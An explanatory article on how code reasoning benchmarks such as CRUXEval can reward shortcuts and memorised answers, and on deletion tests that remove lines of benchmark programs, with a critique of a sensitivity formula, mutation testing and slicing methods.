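# Do code reasoning benchmarks test use of the code in the prompt? What deliberately incomplete programs show

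## What code reasoning benchmarks ask, and how a score can hide a weakness

A code reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions about what computer programs do. Each question shows a short program to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the model has to work out from the text alone what happens when the program runs. Researchers treat the share of correct answers as a measure of how well the model understands code. Older tests such as HumanEval measure how well a model writes code, by giving it a description in English and scoring the program it produces.

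A right answer is weak evidence of understanding if the model could have reached it without using the program in the question. This is quite easy for some programs, and readers can't tell from an ordinary score whether a model has done it.

### Output prediction and input prediction

Most of these questions take one of two forms. Output prediction is the task of stating what a given function returns for a given input. Input prediction runs the other way: the task is to find any input that makes a given function return a given output. The standard academic benchmark for both is CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, introduced with examples like this one (slightly shortened here):

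```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    return s.rstrip("e")
```

The method `rstrip("a")` removes every "a" from the end of a string, stopping at the first other character. In the output question, the model must give the value of `f("xxxxaaee")`. The string ends in "e", so the first line removes nothing. The second line removes both e's, so the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, answered "xxxx", which the function would return if its two lines were swapped.

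For the input question, the model sees the output "xxxxaa" and must give an input that produces it. GPT-4 answered "xxxxaae", which works, but so would "xxxxaaee" or the same string with fifty e's.

A computer marks both tasks. For output prediction, it runs the function on the given input and checks whether the result matches the model's answer. For input prediction, it runs the function on the model's proposed input and checks whether it returns the target. Any input that works passes, so input prediction leaves more room for a lucky guess. Another CRUXEval function returns "Half Life" for whole numbers from 1 to 999 and "Not found" for everything else. If the target is "Not found", a model could pass by naming almost any large number.

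Input prediction is marked leniently, but it isn't easier overall than output prediction, because when guessing fails, the model has to work backwards through the program, which is hard. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on input prediction than on output prediction when it answered directly, but lower on input prediction when it wrote out its steps first.

### Who wrote CRUXEval, and how models score on it now

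Gu and colleagues used Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, to write CRUXEval's functions. They gave it the name of a function from Python's standard library and a couple of examples, and prompted it for a new function that used the named one, plus five test inputs. They did this for 69 library functions, 47 for handling strings and the rest for lists and dictionaries. The model generated 102,000 functions, and running them on the test inputs produced 489,306 input-output pairs.

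Filtering then removed nearly all of the candidate functions. A function had to be between 75 and 300 characters long, use all its arguments, finish within two seconds and raise no errors. The filters also excluded randomness, imports, floating-point arithmetic and sums with two large numbers. The aim was to keep questions that a good programmer could answer in a minute or so without taking notes. The benchmark uses 800 functions drawn at random from those that remained, each 3 to 13 lines long. With a sample of that size, the random choice of functions moves a model's score by about 1.5 percentage points.

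In January 2024 no model was close to solving the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 67% on input prediction and 63% on output prediction. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised those scores to 75% and 82%. Without chain of thought, the best open models stayed below 50% on both tasks.

Newer models have surpassed these scores. Meta's Code World Model reached 94.0% on output prediction when it reasoned in words first, according to *CWM* (2025). The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (IQuest Coder Team, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 98% on both tasks. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 99.2% on output prediction, or about six wrong answers in 800.

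| Model | Input prediction | Output prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 67% | 63% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75% | 82% | Gu and colleagues |
| Code World Model, with reasoning | – | 94.0% | *CWM* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.4% | 98.0% | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 99.2% | Spiess and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 99.2% | Spiess and colleagues |

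The top models' scores on CRUXEval are statistically indistinguishable and have hit a ceiling, so the benchmark is saturated by the definition that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) borrows from Akhtar and colleagues. CRUXEval is even less useful for testing a coding agent, meaning a model with access to tools, because an agent can run the function. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this objection to all execution-prediction benchmarks in *Codoku*. In a pilot, an agent built on GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks.

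Models still have room to improve on newer, harder benchmarks. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceEval, which is built from 10,583 real programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. Models must identify which functions call which others when a program runs. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed calls and invented ones. One of the model's recurring mistakes was to list calls from a branch that the program never took.

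*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) stays closer to CRUXEval's format but uses longer programs, many of them solutions to programming contests. With tools off and reasoning set to high, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases on inputs that led to a short run. It scored 77.0% on inputs that made the same programs run longer, and 65.5% when asked for the values of certain variables partway through a loop. With reasoning at its minimum setting, accuracy on even the short runs fell to 46.2%. Longer inputs also make the numbers bigger and send the program down other branches, so these gaps can't be traced to a single cause. They do show that a model can score near-perfectly on CRUXEval and still fail often on code that is only somewhat harder.

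### Shortcuts and contamination

Besides difficulty, another problem is that a right answer doesn't show where it came from. A model can draw on its prompt, which includes the code, and on what it learned in training, such as the rules of Python, the behaviour of common algorithms, and what a function with a certain name usually does. It always needs some knowledge from training, since a CRUXEval prompt doesn't define `rstrip`. The important question is whether the model uses that knowledge to interpret the code or to answer without relying on the code.

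When the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model often follows its training. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested this by giving open coding models a program and formal rules for the programming language, then asking whether the program would run or break one of the rules. Under standard rules, the models did best on short programs written by people. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules changed what the keywords meant, even though the prompt contained all the information needed to answer correctly.

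*Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses quicksort to show how the same reliance on training can go unnoticed. A common version of this textbook sorting algorithm picks one element of a list as a pivot, collects the smaller elements in one list and the remaining elements in another, sorts both lists the same way and joins them with the pivot in between. Suppose an output prediction question shows this function and the input [3, 1, 2]. A model would get the same mark whether it traced the splits and joins to reach [1, 2, 3] or recognised quicksort, remembered that it sorts, and wrote down [1, 2, 3] without following the code.

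Recognising quicksort is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without using the specific code provided. Shortcuts don't have to involve a famous algorithm. A model might have learned that functions with a certain structure tend to return their input with small changes, and do well by guessing that kind of output. Shortcuts may work fairly well on CRUXEval, because each function started from a well-known library function and had to stay short.

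Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data, which lets the model take a shortcut by remembering the answer. But quicksort questions allow a shortcut even if nobody has published that exact question. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes alongside CRUXEval, uses dated contest problems so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data. That guards against contamination, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts on a new problem whose solution is an old algorithm.

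CRUXEval's functions were new when it came out, but they have been public since January 2024, and later models may well have trained on them. An experiment by Gu and colleagues gives some idea of how much near-contamination can help. They fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on almost 140,000 similar examples, and half of the training mixture used functions from the benchmark itself with different inputs. The training raised the model's accuracy to that of GPT-4 answering directly, but it levelled off below 70%, far short of the 99% that recent models reach.

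The results for GPT-5.2 look more suspicious. Spiess and colleagues took 684 CRUXEval functions and gave each of them ten new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% on the original inputs to 80% on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro got every input right for 97% of the functions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. When the researchers kept the original functions and inputs but reworded the instructions to tell the model to pay attention to types and errors, GPT-5.2 fell to 76%. The new wording itself caused some of this drop. Across the original and new inputs, it led GPT-5.2 to wrongly predict an error in about 4% of the cases that it had previously got right.

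A model that had memorised the benchmark in its usual wording would behave like this, but Spiess and colleagues did not test for contamination. They also ran the models on default settings, and an unlucky setting could explain part of the result. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on the published benchmark but performed very differently on a slightly changed version of it.

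### What an inflated score conceals

A little arithmetic makes the risk exact. Suppose a model can answer a fraction *u* of the questions by following the code. On the others, suppose a shortcut produces the right answer with probability *g*. Assuming shortcuts never spoil an answer that the model would otherwise get right, its score is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *g*.

If *u* is 60% and *g* is 50%, the score is 80%. The model fails to follow the code on 40% of the questions, but only 20% of its answers are wrong. Even a model that scores 99% could be following the code on only 90% of the questions, if shortcuts give the right answer on 90% of the rest.

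Competent programmers recognise quicksort without tracing it by hand, and a model can reasonably do the same. If the job consists of familiar functions that do what they appear to do, this shortcut is efficient and the benchmark score is a decent forecast of performance. The score is less reliable as evidence of performance on other code.

Štorek and colleagues point to two cases where that inference fails. Much of the code inside a company or a large project is specific to it. An insurer's premium calculation, for example, follows rules that appear in no textbook, so a model cannot recognise it and must use the code it is given. A benchmark that a model can pass by recognition does not test this ability.

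This weakness also matters for finding bugs. Correct code and vulnerable code often differ by only one line, and Štorek and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which models struggled to tell the two apart when the difference was subtle. In the quicksort above, the second list holds the elements that are at least as large as the pivot. Deleting one equals sign restricts it to elements larger than the pivot, and the function then loses duplicates, so [3, 1, 3] comes back as [1, 3]. The code still looks like quicksort and still sorts [3, 1, 2] correctly. A model that answers from recognition will say [1, 3, 3] and miss the bug, and its scores on ordinary sorting questions would not have revealed the weakness.

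The score can't distinguish the two routes, so a test has to change the question. Štorek and colleagues do this by removing code. If we delete only the lines of the quicksort function that split the list, the remaining code tries to join two lists that it never created, and Python would stop with an error. A model that still gives the sorted list when asked for the output again cannot have worked it out from the deleted lines. Ten models in their study similarly kept giving CRUXEval's original answers to functions with lines missing.

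## How incomplete versions of a program are made

An incomplete version is a copy of a benchmark question with one or more lines of code deleted or blanked out. A deletion test compares a model's score on intact code with its score on these copies. Testers can damage the code in several ways, and the method they choose affects whether the program still runs and whether the model can tell that something is missing.

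### Deleting, blanking and replacing lines

This function is a simplified version of one that Gu and colleagues print in their paper on CRUXEval:

```python
def f(text):
    while "77777" in text:
        text = text.replace("77777", "seg", 1)
    return text
```

As long as the string contains five 7s in a row, the loop replaces them with "seg". For the input "7747777722" the function returns "774seg22". A tester could damage it in any of these ways (`pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing):

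| Change | What happens when the code runs | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the `replace` line | Error before anything runs, because the loop is empty | A loop with nothing in it |
| Put the comment `# line removed` in its place | The same error, because Python ignores comments | A note that a line is missing |
| Put `pass` in its place | The loop never ends | A legal program with an odd loop |
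| Delete the whole loop | It returns "7747777722" | A working function that returns its input |
| Delete the whole function | There is nothing to run | Only the input and the instructions |

Plain deletion leaves no explicit sign of a gap, but it often breaks the program in ways a careful reader would notice. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so deleting the only line in a loop causes an error before the program runs. Deleting an assignment causes an error later, when another line uses a variable that doesn't exist. Deleting a `return` line may cause no error, because the function then returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing".

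A visible marker shows the model that code is missing and where. If the marker is a comment, the program runs or fails exactly as it would after plain deletion. A placeholder such as `???` isn't legal Python, so it always stops the program. With a marker, the model doesn't have to work out whether strange code is deliberate. But a model that knows where the gap is may fill it with a guess.

Replacing code with `pass` avoids the empty-loop error. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), which describes how Google deletes code to check its tests, mentions this fix for Python blocks. It also lists code that is best not deleted if a program has to compile, including declarations and `return` statements. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, describe a Java tool that avoids some of these limits by using default values. For example, when the tool removes the text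 stored in a variable, it stores an empty string instead, so later lines can still use the variable. The tool also sets a time limit, since a deletion can create an endless loop like the one in the table.

An incomplete program that still runs has its own correct output, which makes a model's answer easier to interpret. If the whole loop is removed, a model that follows the remaining code should answer "7747777722". If it answers "774seg22", that answer must have come from something other than the remaining code. When an incomplete program only produces an error, no output value is correct.

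Removing the whole program shows how often a model can guess the answer from the input alone. That rate is a useful baseline, but it can't show which parts of the code the model uses when the program is present.

### Deleting every combination of lines

Štorek and colleagues made incomplete programs simply by deleting lines from the 800 CRUXEval functions. They kept each function's signature, the `def` line with its name and arguments, and deleted every possible combination of the other lines. This produced 71,994 incomplete versions, or about 90 per function.

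The code has no marker showing that lines were deleted, but the output prediction prompt contains an instruction, both before and after the code, to give the result of executing it "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) uses almost the same wording in a task where the model first chooses which of two programs to trace, so this general warning doesn't reveal the deletion. The input prediction prompt has no such warning.

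Štorek and colleagues also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, up to where the output value belongs. This makes answers easy to mark, but it leaves no natural place in the reply for a warning that the code would crash.

The number of incomplete versions grows exponentially with the length of the function. Each of the *n* lines below the signature can be kept or removed, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. One of these is the intact function, leaving 2ⁿ − 1 incomplete versions. In CRUXEval, *n* ranges from 2 to 12.

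| Lines that can go | Incomplete versions | Versions missing only one line | Smallest possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 50% of lines |
| 3 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 33% |
| 6 | 63 | 6 (10%) | 17% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 (1%) | 10% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 12 (0.3%) | 8% |

If every version counts equally, long functions dominate the average. A single function with 12 deletable lines supplies almost 6% of all versions, as many as 1,365 functions with two deletable lines would supply. The benchmark has only 800 functions.

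Suppose a model still gives the original answer on 6 of the 7 versions of a short function and on 102 of the 1,023 versions of a long one. Pooling all 1,030 versions gives an accuracy of 10%, nearly the same as for the long function alone. Averaging within each function first and then across the two gives 48%.

Štorek and colleagues formally define semantic recall sensitivity using the second method, which gives every function equal weight. Semantic recall means using what the code in the prompt does when it runs, and sensitivity is how much success on a task depends on it. Their graphs, however, show accuracy "aggregated by percentage of lines removed", which could mean that either each version or each function counts equally at a given percentage. The difference could matter most for GPT-4.1, which they tested on a random eighth of each dataset to save money. If that meant 100 functions,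 one or two very long ones could sway a result that counts each version equally.

Grouping by percentage also changes which functions are in each group, whichever way the results were averaged. Deleting even one line from a function with three deletable lines removes a third of them, so that function contributes nothing to the left side of the graph. Every result below 15% comes from functions with at least seven deletable lines, while the results at 50% also include functions with only two. Comparing 10% with 50% therefore partly compares different functions.

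Weighting functions equally also doesn't give small deletions more weight. A function with ten deletable lines has 1,023 incomplete versions, of which 672 are missing four, five or six lines and only ten are missing a single line. An average over all of them mostly measures how a model performs when about half of the deletable lines are gone. To learn whether a model detects one missing line, a tester would have to report the single-line deletions separately.

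### How the input decides which lines matter

Some deletions make no difference to the answer. This function removes spaces from both ends of a string, changes capitals to lower case and returns the string reversed:

```python
def f(s):
    s = s.strip()
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1]
```

The intact function returns "cba" for both "abc" and " AbC", which starts with a space. Its seven incomplete versions treat the two inputs very differently:

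| Deleted lines | Result for "abc" | Result for " AbC" |
|---|---|---|
| `strip` | "cba" | "cba " |
| `lower` | "cba" | "CbA" |
| `strip` and `lower` | "cba" | "CbA " |
| `return`, alone or with one other line (3 versions) | `None` | `None` |
| All three | Error | Error |

Three of the seven versions still give the original answer for "abc", but none do for " AbC". A model that answers "cba" for "abc" when the `strip` line is missing may have followed the remaining code correctly, so it would be a mistake to count that answer as a shortcut.

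The source of a benchmark's inputs can affect a deletion test. While developing CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues tried using different models to write the questions. Code Llama 34B predicted the output correctly for 51% of the questions written by GPT-3.5, but for only 25% of those it had written itself. After looking at some samples, they attributed the difference to GPT-3.5's more predictable inputs, such as "abcde" instead of "mai2!". If the input is "abcde", deleting a line that strips spaces or lowercases letters doesn't change the output. Predictable inputs probably make questions about the complete program easier and increase the number of lines that can be deleted without changing the output.

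The layout of the code matters too. If the programmer had put the reversal on its own line, `s = s[::-1]`, and ended with `return s`, the program would do the same thing but have 15 incomplete versions instead of seven. Only three of them would return "cba" for "abc", so the share of harmless deletions would fall from 43% to 20%.

Variable names can affect whether deleting a line changes the result. In both versions of the CRUXEval example with `rstrip`, the first line leaves "xxxxaaee" unchanged. The shortened version shown earlier keeps using the variable `s`, so deleting this line doesn't change the answer. Gu and colleagues store the result of the first line under a new name, `string_x`, which the next line uses, so deleting the first line from their version causes an error.

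For input prediction, the benchmark's own input matters less because the model can give a different one. Suppose the target output is "cba" and only the `return` line of the reversing function is left. A model could work backwards from that line to "abc". If the marking program runs the original function on "abc", it gets "cba" and marks the model right. The model would be marked right even if the benchmark's own input was " AbC", for which every deletion changes the output.

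### The same problem in mutation testing

In mutation testing, software engineers damage a program on purpose to find out how good their tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with a small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. A surviving mutant may indicate a gap in the tests.

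The statement-deletion operator makes mutants by removing one statement at a time. Deng, Offutt and Li (2013) argued in *Empirical Evaluation of the Statement Deletion Mutation Operator* that deletion alone is enough to get very good tests. According to Maton and colleagues' summary of the results, tests that killed every deletion mutant also killed an average of 92% of the mutants from a full set of operators, and deletion needed 81% fewer mutants than the full set.

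A deletion test damages programs in much the same way, but it evaluates a language model instead of a set of tests. It also shares the well-known problem of equivalent mutants, which no test can distinguish from the original program. *Mutation Testing* (Wong, 2013) defines them as mutants that behave like the original on every possible input. A mutant that changes the condition `a > 3` to `a ≥ 3` isn't equivalent, even though it behaves like the original for every value of `a` except 3.

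Wong also gives three conditions that a test must meet to expose a mutant, which explain why some deletions are harmless. The program has to reach the changed line, the change has to affect the program's state (its stored values), and that effect has to carry through to the output. Deleting a line in a branch that the program never takes fails the first condition. When the reversing function runs on "abc", the program reaches the `strip` line, but the line changes nothing, so deleting it fails the second. *STMutants* (2026), a dataset of mutants for industrial control programs, describes a case that fails the third, in which the program overwrites the changed variable before anything reads it.

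*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of all generated mutants are equivalent. In its own check of 100 mutants that were hard to kill, 11 were equivalent. Deletion seems to produce relatively few equivalent mutants, according to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018).

These figures don't apply to CRUXEval, because each CRUXEval question uses only one input. Deleting `strip` changes the output for " abc", so it doesn't create an equivalent mutant, but it doesn't change the answer to a question that uses only "abc". Maton and colleagues found 722 similar cases in 27 Java projects. The tests run these "pseudo-tested" statements, but no test fails when one is deleted. They examined 119 cases by hand and traced most to weaknesses in the tests, such as missing tests or incomplete checks. A CRUXEval question is like a test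 suite with a single test, so a line can easily affect the output for other inputs without affecting the answer.

Equivalent mutants distort the score in mutation testing because, as *STMutants* puts it, they inflate the denominator. The score counts them as faults the tests missed, even though they aren't faults. Similarly, harmless deletions in a deletion test can make a model that reads the code correctly appear to ignore it. This problem is much easier to fix in a benchmark because a tester can run both programs on the one input that matters and compare the outputs, whereas no general method can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input. The interpreter baseline is the share of incomplete versions that still give the original answer.

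### Finding the lines that matter with dynamic slicing

A tester who wants to delete only lines that affect the result has to find them first. Dynamic slicing, a debugging technique, finds them for one input at a time. A tool runs the program and records which lines it executes. It then works backwards from the output, keeping the line that produced it, the lines that last set the variables used there, and any conditions that caused those lines to run. It repeats this for every line it keeps until it gets back to the input.

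When the function that replaces 7s runs on "7747777722", the `return` line uses a value that the `replace` line set. The `replace` line ran because the loop's condition was true, so the slice contains all three lines below the signature. For "123", the condition is false, so the `replace` line never runs and the function returns its original input. The slice therefore contains only the `return` line, and deleting the loop would not change the answer.

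Slicing can still keep lines that make no difference. In the reversing function, the `return` line uses a string from the `lower` line, which uses a string from the `strip` line. The slice includes all three lines even for "abc", which the `strip` and `lower` lines leave unchanged, because slicing tracks where a value came from and doesn't check whether each step changed it. A tester who deleted lines from this slice would still make some deletions that don't affect the result.

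Critical slicing deals with this by deleting the lines. The method goes back to *Critical Slicing for Software Fault Localization* (DeMillo, Pan and Spafford, 1996), and *The efficiency of critical slicing in fault localization* (Al-Khanjari, Woodward and colleagues) describes it as based on the statement-deletion operator. A tool removes one statement, runs the program again on the same input, and counts the statement as critical if the result changes. In the reversing function, only the `return` line is critical for the input "abc", while all three lines are critical for " AbC".

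Deleting one line at a time can miss lines that duplicate each other's effect. If a function changed its input to lower case twice, removing either line would leave the answer unchanged, so critical slicing would count neither as critical, even though removing both could change the answer. The opposite can happen when a function reverses a string twice. Removing one reversal usually changes the answer, but removing both restores it.

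Štorek and colleagues tried every combination, which covers all of these cases. Long programs would have too many combinations to run, but CRUXEval's functions are short enough for Python to run every version. A tester could then discard the versions that still give the original answer before showing any to a model.

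## How the drop is scored, and what was found on CRUXEval

To compare results from a deletion test, a tester has to reduce thousands of right and wrong answers to a number. Štorek and colleagues propose a formula that behaves sensibly on simple examples but has defects that show up on a real benchmark. Their main results for CRUXEval rely on a simpler measure, which is how quickly accuracy falls as code is deleted, both for ten language models and for Python itself.

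### The formula

Let *R*(*C*) be a model's score on the intact code *C*, and let *R*(*C′*) be its score on an incomplete version *C′*. For a function with *N* incomplete versions, Štorek and colleagues define semantic recall sensitivity as

Sens(*C*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [*R*(*C*) − *R*(*C′*)] / [*R*(*C*) + ε]

where Σ adds up the terms for all the incomplete versions.

The numerator is the number of points the model loses when those lines are removed. Dividing by the intact score makes the drop relative, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts the same as a fall from 40% to 20%. The small positive constant ε prevents division by zero when the model fails the intact question. Dividing the sum by *N* gives the average over all incomplete versions, and averaging over all questions gives the benchmark's sensitivity.

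A sensitivity of 1 means the model never gives the right answer once anything is missing, and 0 means that the deletions don't lower its accuracy on average.

The function that strips spaces, lowercases letters and reverses the string has seven incomplete versions. When intact, it returns "cba" for both "abc" and " AbC". The table treats Python as if it were a model, counts a crash as a wrong answer and ignores ε.

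| Who answers | Input | Versions that still get "cba" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | "abc" | 3 of 7 | 4/7, or 0.57 |
| Python | " AbC" | 0 of 7 | 1 |
| A model that always answers "cba" | Either | 7 of 7 | 0 |

Python runs the code exactly as written but scores only 0.57 on "abc", because three of the deletions are harmless. A model's sensitivity therefore means little until we compare it with Python's on the same questions. Even then, a model that answered "error" whenever a line was missing would score 1 on "abc", higher than Python, despite being wrong about all three harmless deletions. Discarding the harmless versions beforehand fixes both problems, because Python then gets the maximum score of 1 on every question that has any versions left.

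### Questions that the model already fails

The formula doesn't work for questions that the model gets wrong when the code is intact. Štorek and colleagues generated one answer per question with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word or word fragment, and marked it by exact match. *R*(*C*) is therefore either 1 or 0, and when it is 0, the denominator is just ε.

This can easily happen with the "Half Life" function from CRUXEval. Its body has three lines. The first is an `if` that checks whether the number is between 1 and 999, the second returns "Half Life" if it is, and the third returns "Not found". For the input 6173 the answer is "Not found", but Gu and colleagues report that GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life", even with chain of thought. Deleting the first two lines leaves only `return 'Not found'`, which almost any model would get right. Suppose a model gets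 this version right but fails the intact question and the other six incomplete versions. Its average score on the incomplete versions is 1/7, so its sensitivity is −1/7 divided by ε.

Štorek and colleagues specify only that ε is positive. If ε is 0.001, the sensitivity for this question is −143. One such question would lower the average of an 800-question benchmark to 0.82 even if the other 799 scored a perfect 1. If ε is one millionth, the same question would lower the average to about −178.

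A model that fails the intact question and all its incomplete versions gets a sensitivity of 0 on that question, the same score it would get for ignoring the deletions. A model's average sensitivity therefore cannot exceed the share of intact questions it solves. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 18% of the intact input prediction questions, so its average sensitivity could not exceed 0.18, however much it relied on the code.

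Sampling several answers per question would make *R*(*C*) a fraction, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. When Gu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4 with chain of thought, all ten were wrong on 54 output questions and 65 input questions.

Averaging the scores before dividing works better. Suppose there are two questions, the "Half Life" question above and one that the model solves on intact code and still answers correctly on half of the incomplete versions. With ε at 0.001, averaging the two sensitivities gives −71. Pooling the scores instead gives a reasonable result, a relative drop of 36%, because accuracy falls from 50% on intact code to 32% on incomplete code.

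### Why the score isn't the area under a curve

The formula averages over every combination of deleted lines, so mid-sized deletions dominate the result. Štorek and colleagues describe it as the area under a curve that shows how performance degrades as more code is deleted, which would be true if every amount of deletion counted equally.

The effect is large for a function with ten deletable lines. Suppose a model gives the original answer until a certain number of lines are gone and always fails after that:

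| The model fails once this many lines are gone | Formula | Each amount of deletion weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The second row is the most worrying because the model misses every single-line deletion but still scores 0.99 under the formula, almost the same as a model that catches them all. A test meant to reveal careless reading should clearly separate these two models.

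### A property of the benchmark, measured through models

Štorek and colleagues define sensitivity as a property of a task, but they calculate it from a model's scores. The question about "abc" therefore has a sensitivity of 0.57 for a model that follows the code and 0 for one that always answers "cba". They acknowledge that the estimate is "model-dependent" and combine results across models to describe the benchmark.

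Combining results from several models makes the estimate depend less on any one of them, but it still depends on which models the testers chose. If a new model follows code where older ones guessed, the benchmark's measured sensitivity will rise even though its questions haven't changed. A result from 2025 is therefore best read as describing both CRUXEval and the models tested.

### The ten models and how they answered

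That group consists of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight of the nine form four pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same family. The table shows the scores that Štorek and colleagues measured on intact CRUXEval functions.

| Model | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
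| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 36.5% | 54.0% |
| Codestral 22B | 44.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 31.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.6% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5% | 19.3% |

These scores are far below the 99% that the best models now reach on output prediction, partly because the pre-written start of the reply forced the models to answer without working through the code first. When Gu and colleagues let GPT-3.5 write out its steps, its score rose from 50% to 63% on output prediction but stayed at 49% on input prediction.

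The layout of the prompt may have lowered scores on input prediction. Štorek and colleagues put the known output before the function call, as in `assert "cba" == f(??)`. CRUXEval's own prompt puts the call first, and Gu and colleagues suspected that putting the output first is less natural for models. When they fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on one order and tested it on the other, its accuracy on input prediction was almost ten points lower than with matching orders. They also gave open models a few worked examples, while Štorek and colleagues gave none. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Code Llama 34B scored 46.5% on input prediction without fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same company with twice as many parameters, is unlikely to really be so much worse at the task.

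This affects the deletion test because a relative drop divides by the intact score. If the prompt causes many of the failures on intact code, the drop partly measures how well the model handles the prompt.

None of the ten is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Štorek and colleagues said they left out reasoning models because these produce answers so differently that it would be harder to isolate the effect of where code sits in a long prompt, and because they are expensive to run. Only the cost applies to the deletion test, which showed each function without surrounding code. With 71,994 incomplete versions and two tasks, a full run takes almost 144,000 answers per model.

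### How fast Python's accuracy falls

To find out how often deletions are harmless, Štorek and colleagues ran all the incomplete versions in Python and checked how many still returned the original output. This interpreter baseline is 100% for intact code. Deleting one line lowers it by 76.14 percentage points, so about 24% of those deletions don't change the output. The baseline approaches zero once more than 20% of the lines are gone.

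These figures may look inconsistent, because deleting one line from a function with four deletable lines already removes 25% of them. The mix of functions at each percentage probably explains the figures. At 25%, a function with four deletable lines contributes four versions, each missing one line, while a function with 12 contributes 220, each missing three. If every version counts equally, the long functions carry the most weight, and a program rarely returns the right answer without three of its lines.

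The baseline covers only output prediction, because Python can run a function forwards but can't run it backwards from an output to an input. A fair baseline for input prediction would need a program that searches for an input that makes the incomplete version return the target output, then checks that input against the original function.

Even a solver that uses the code perfectly can show a smaller drop on input prediction than on output prediction. For the reversing function with the target "cba" and the benchmark input " AbC", every deletion changes the answer in output prediction, so Python's sensitivity is 1. In input prediction, three of the seven incomplete versions still contain the `return` line. A perfect solver could find "abc" for all three, and the marking program would accept it. No input makes the other four versions return "cba", so the solver's sensitivity is 4/7.

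### How fast the models' accuracy falls

As lines are removed, the models' accuracy falls much more slowly than Python's. Štorek and colleagues report that removing half of the lines causes a relative drop of 44.15% on input prediction and 59.74% on output prediction. They fitted an exponential curve to each model's results and concluded that CRUXEval has low semantic recall sensitivity and that models make up for missing code by matching familiar patterns.

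A relative drop doesn't show how many answers remain correct. On intact code, the ten models average 38.5% accuracy on input prediction and 44.5% on output prediction. Applying the reported drops to those averages leaves about 22% and 18%. These estimates are rough because the published drops may weight the models differently, but they give the right scale. With half of the code removed, the models still gave CRUXEval's original output in roughly one case in six, while running the remaining code in Python almost never produced it.

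For output prediction, then, harmless deletions can't explain most of the gap. The evidence for input prediction is weaker. The smaller drop on that task might mean that models rely on shortcuts more often, but it could also come from lenient marking. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much each contributes.

Štorek and colleagues report that accuracy falls more sharply for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Coder V2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B than for smaller models, and they take this as a sign that larger models rely more on the code. The earlier version of the paper makes this comparison only for output prediction.

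Size may not explain this, because these four models also have the four highest output prediction scores on intact code and so can lose more points. If two models both lose 60% of their accuracy, one that starts at 77% loses 46 points, while one that starts at 21% loses fewer than 13. The researchers plotted plain accuracy, which would make the stronger model's line look much steeper even though the relative drop is identical. To show that larger models use the code more, they would need to compare relative drops model by model, but they give only one pair of percentages for all ten models.

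The GPT-4.1 result is also less precise than the others. It comes from only about 100 questions, so chance alone could move the intact score of 77% by roughly eight points in either direction.

### Measuring the value of code in bits

The problem with the sensitivity formula is that it divides by a score that can be zero. V-usable information, an older measure of how much an input helps a model, avoids this by subtracting instead of dividing. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) used it to study how hard datasets are and which parts of an input models rely on.

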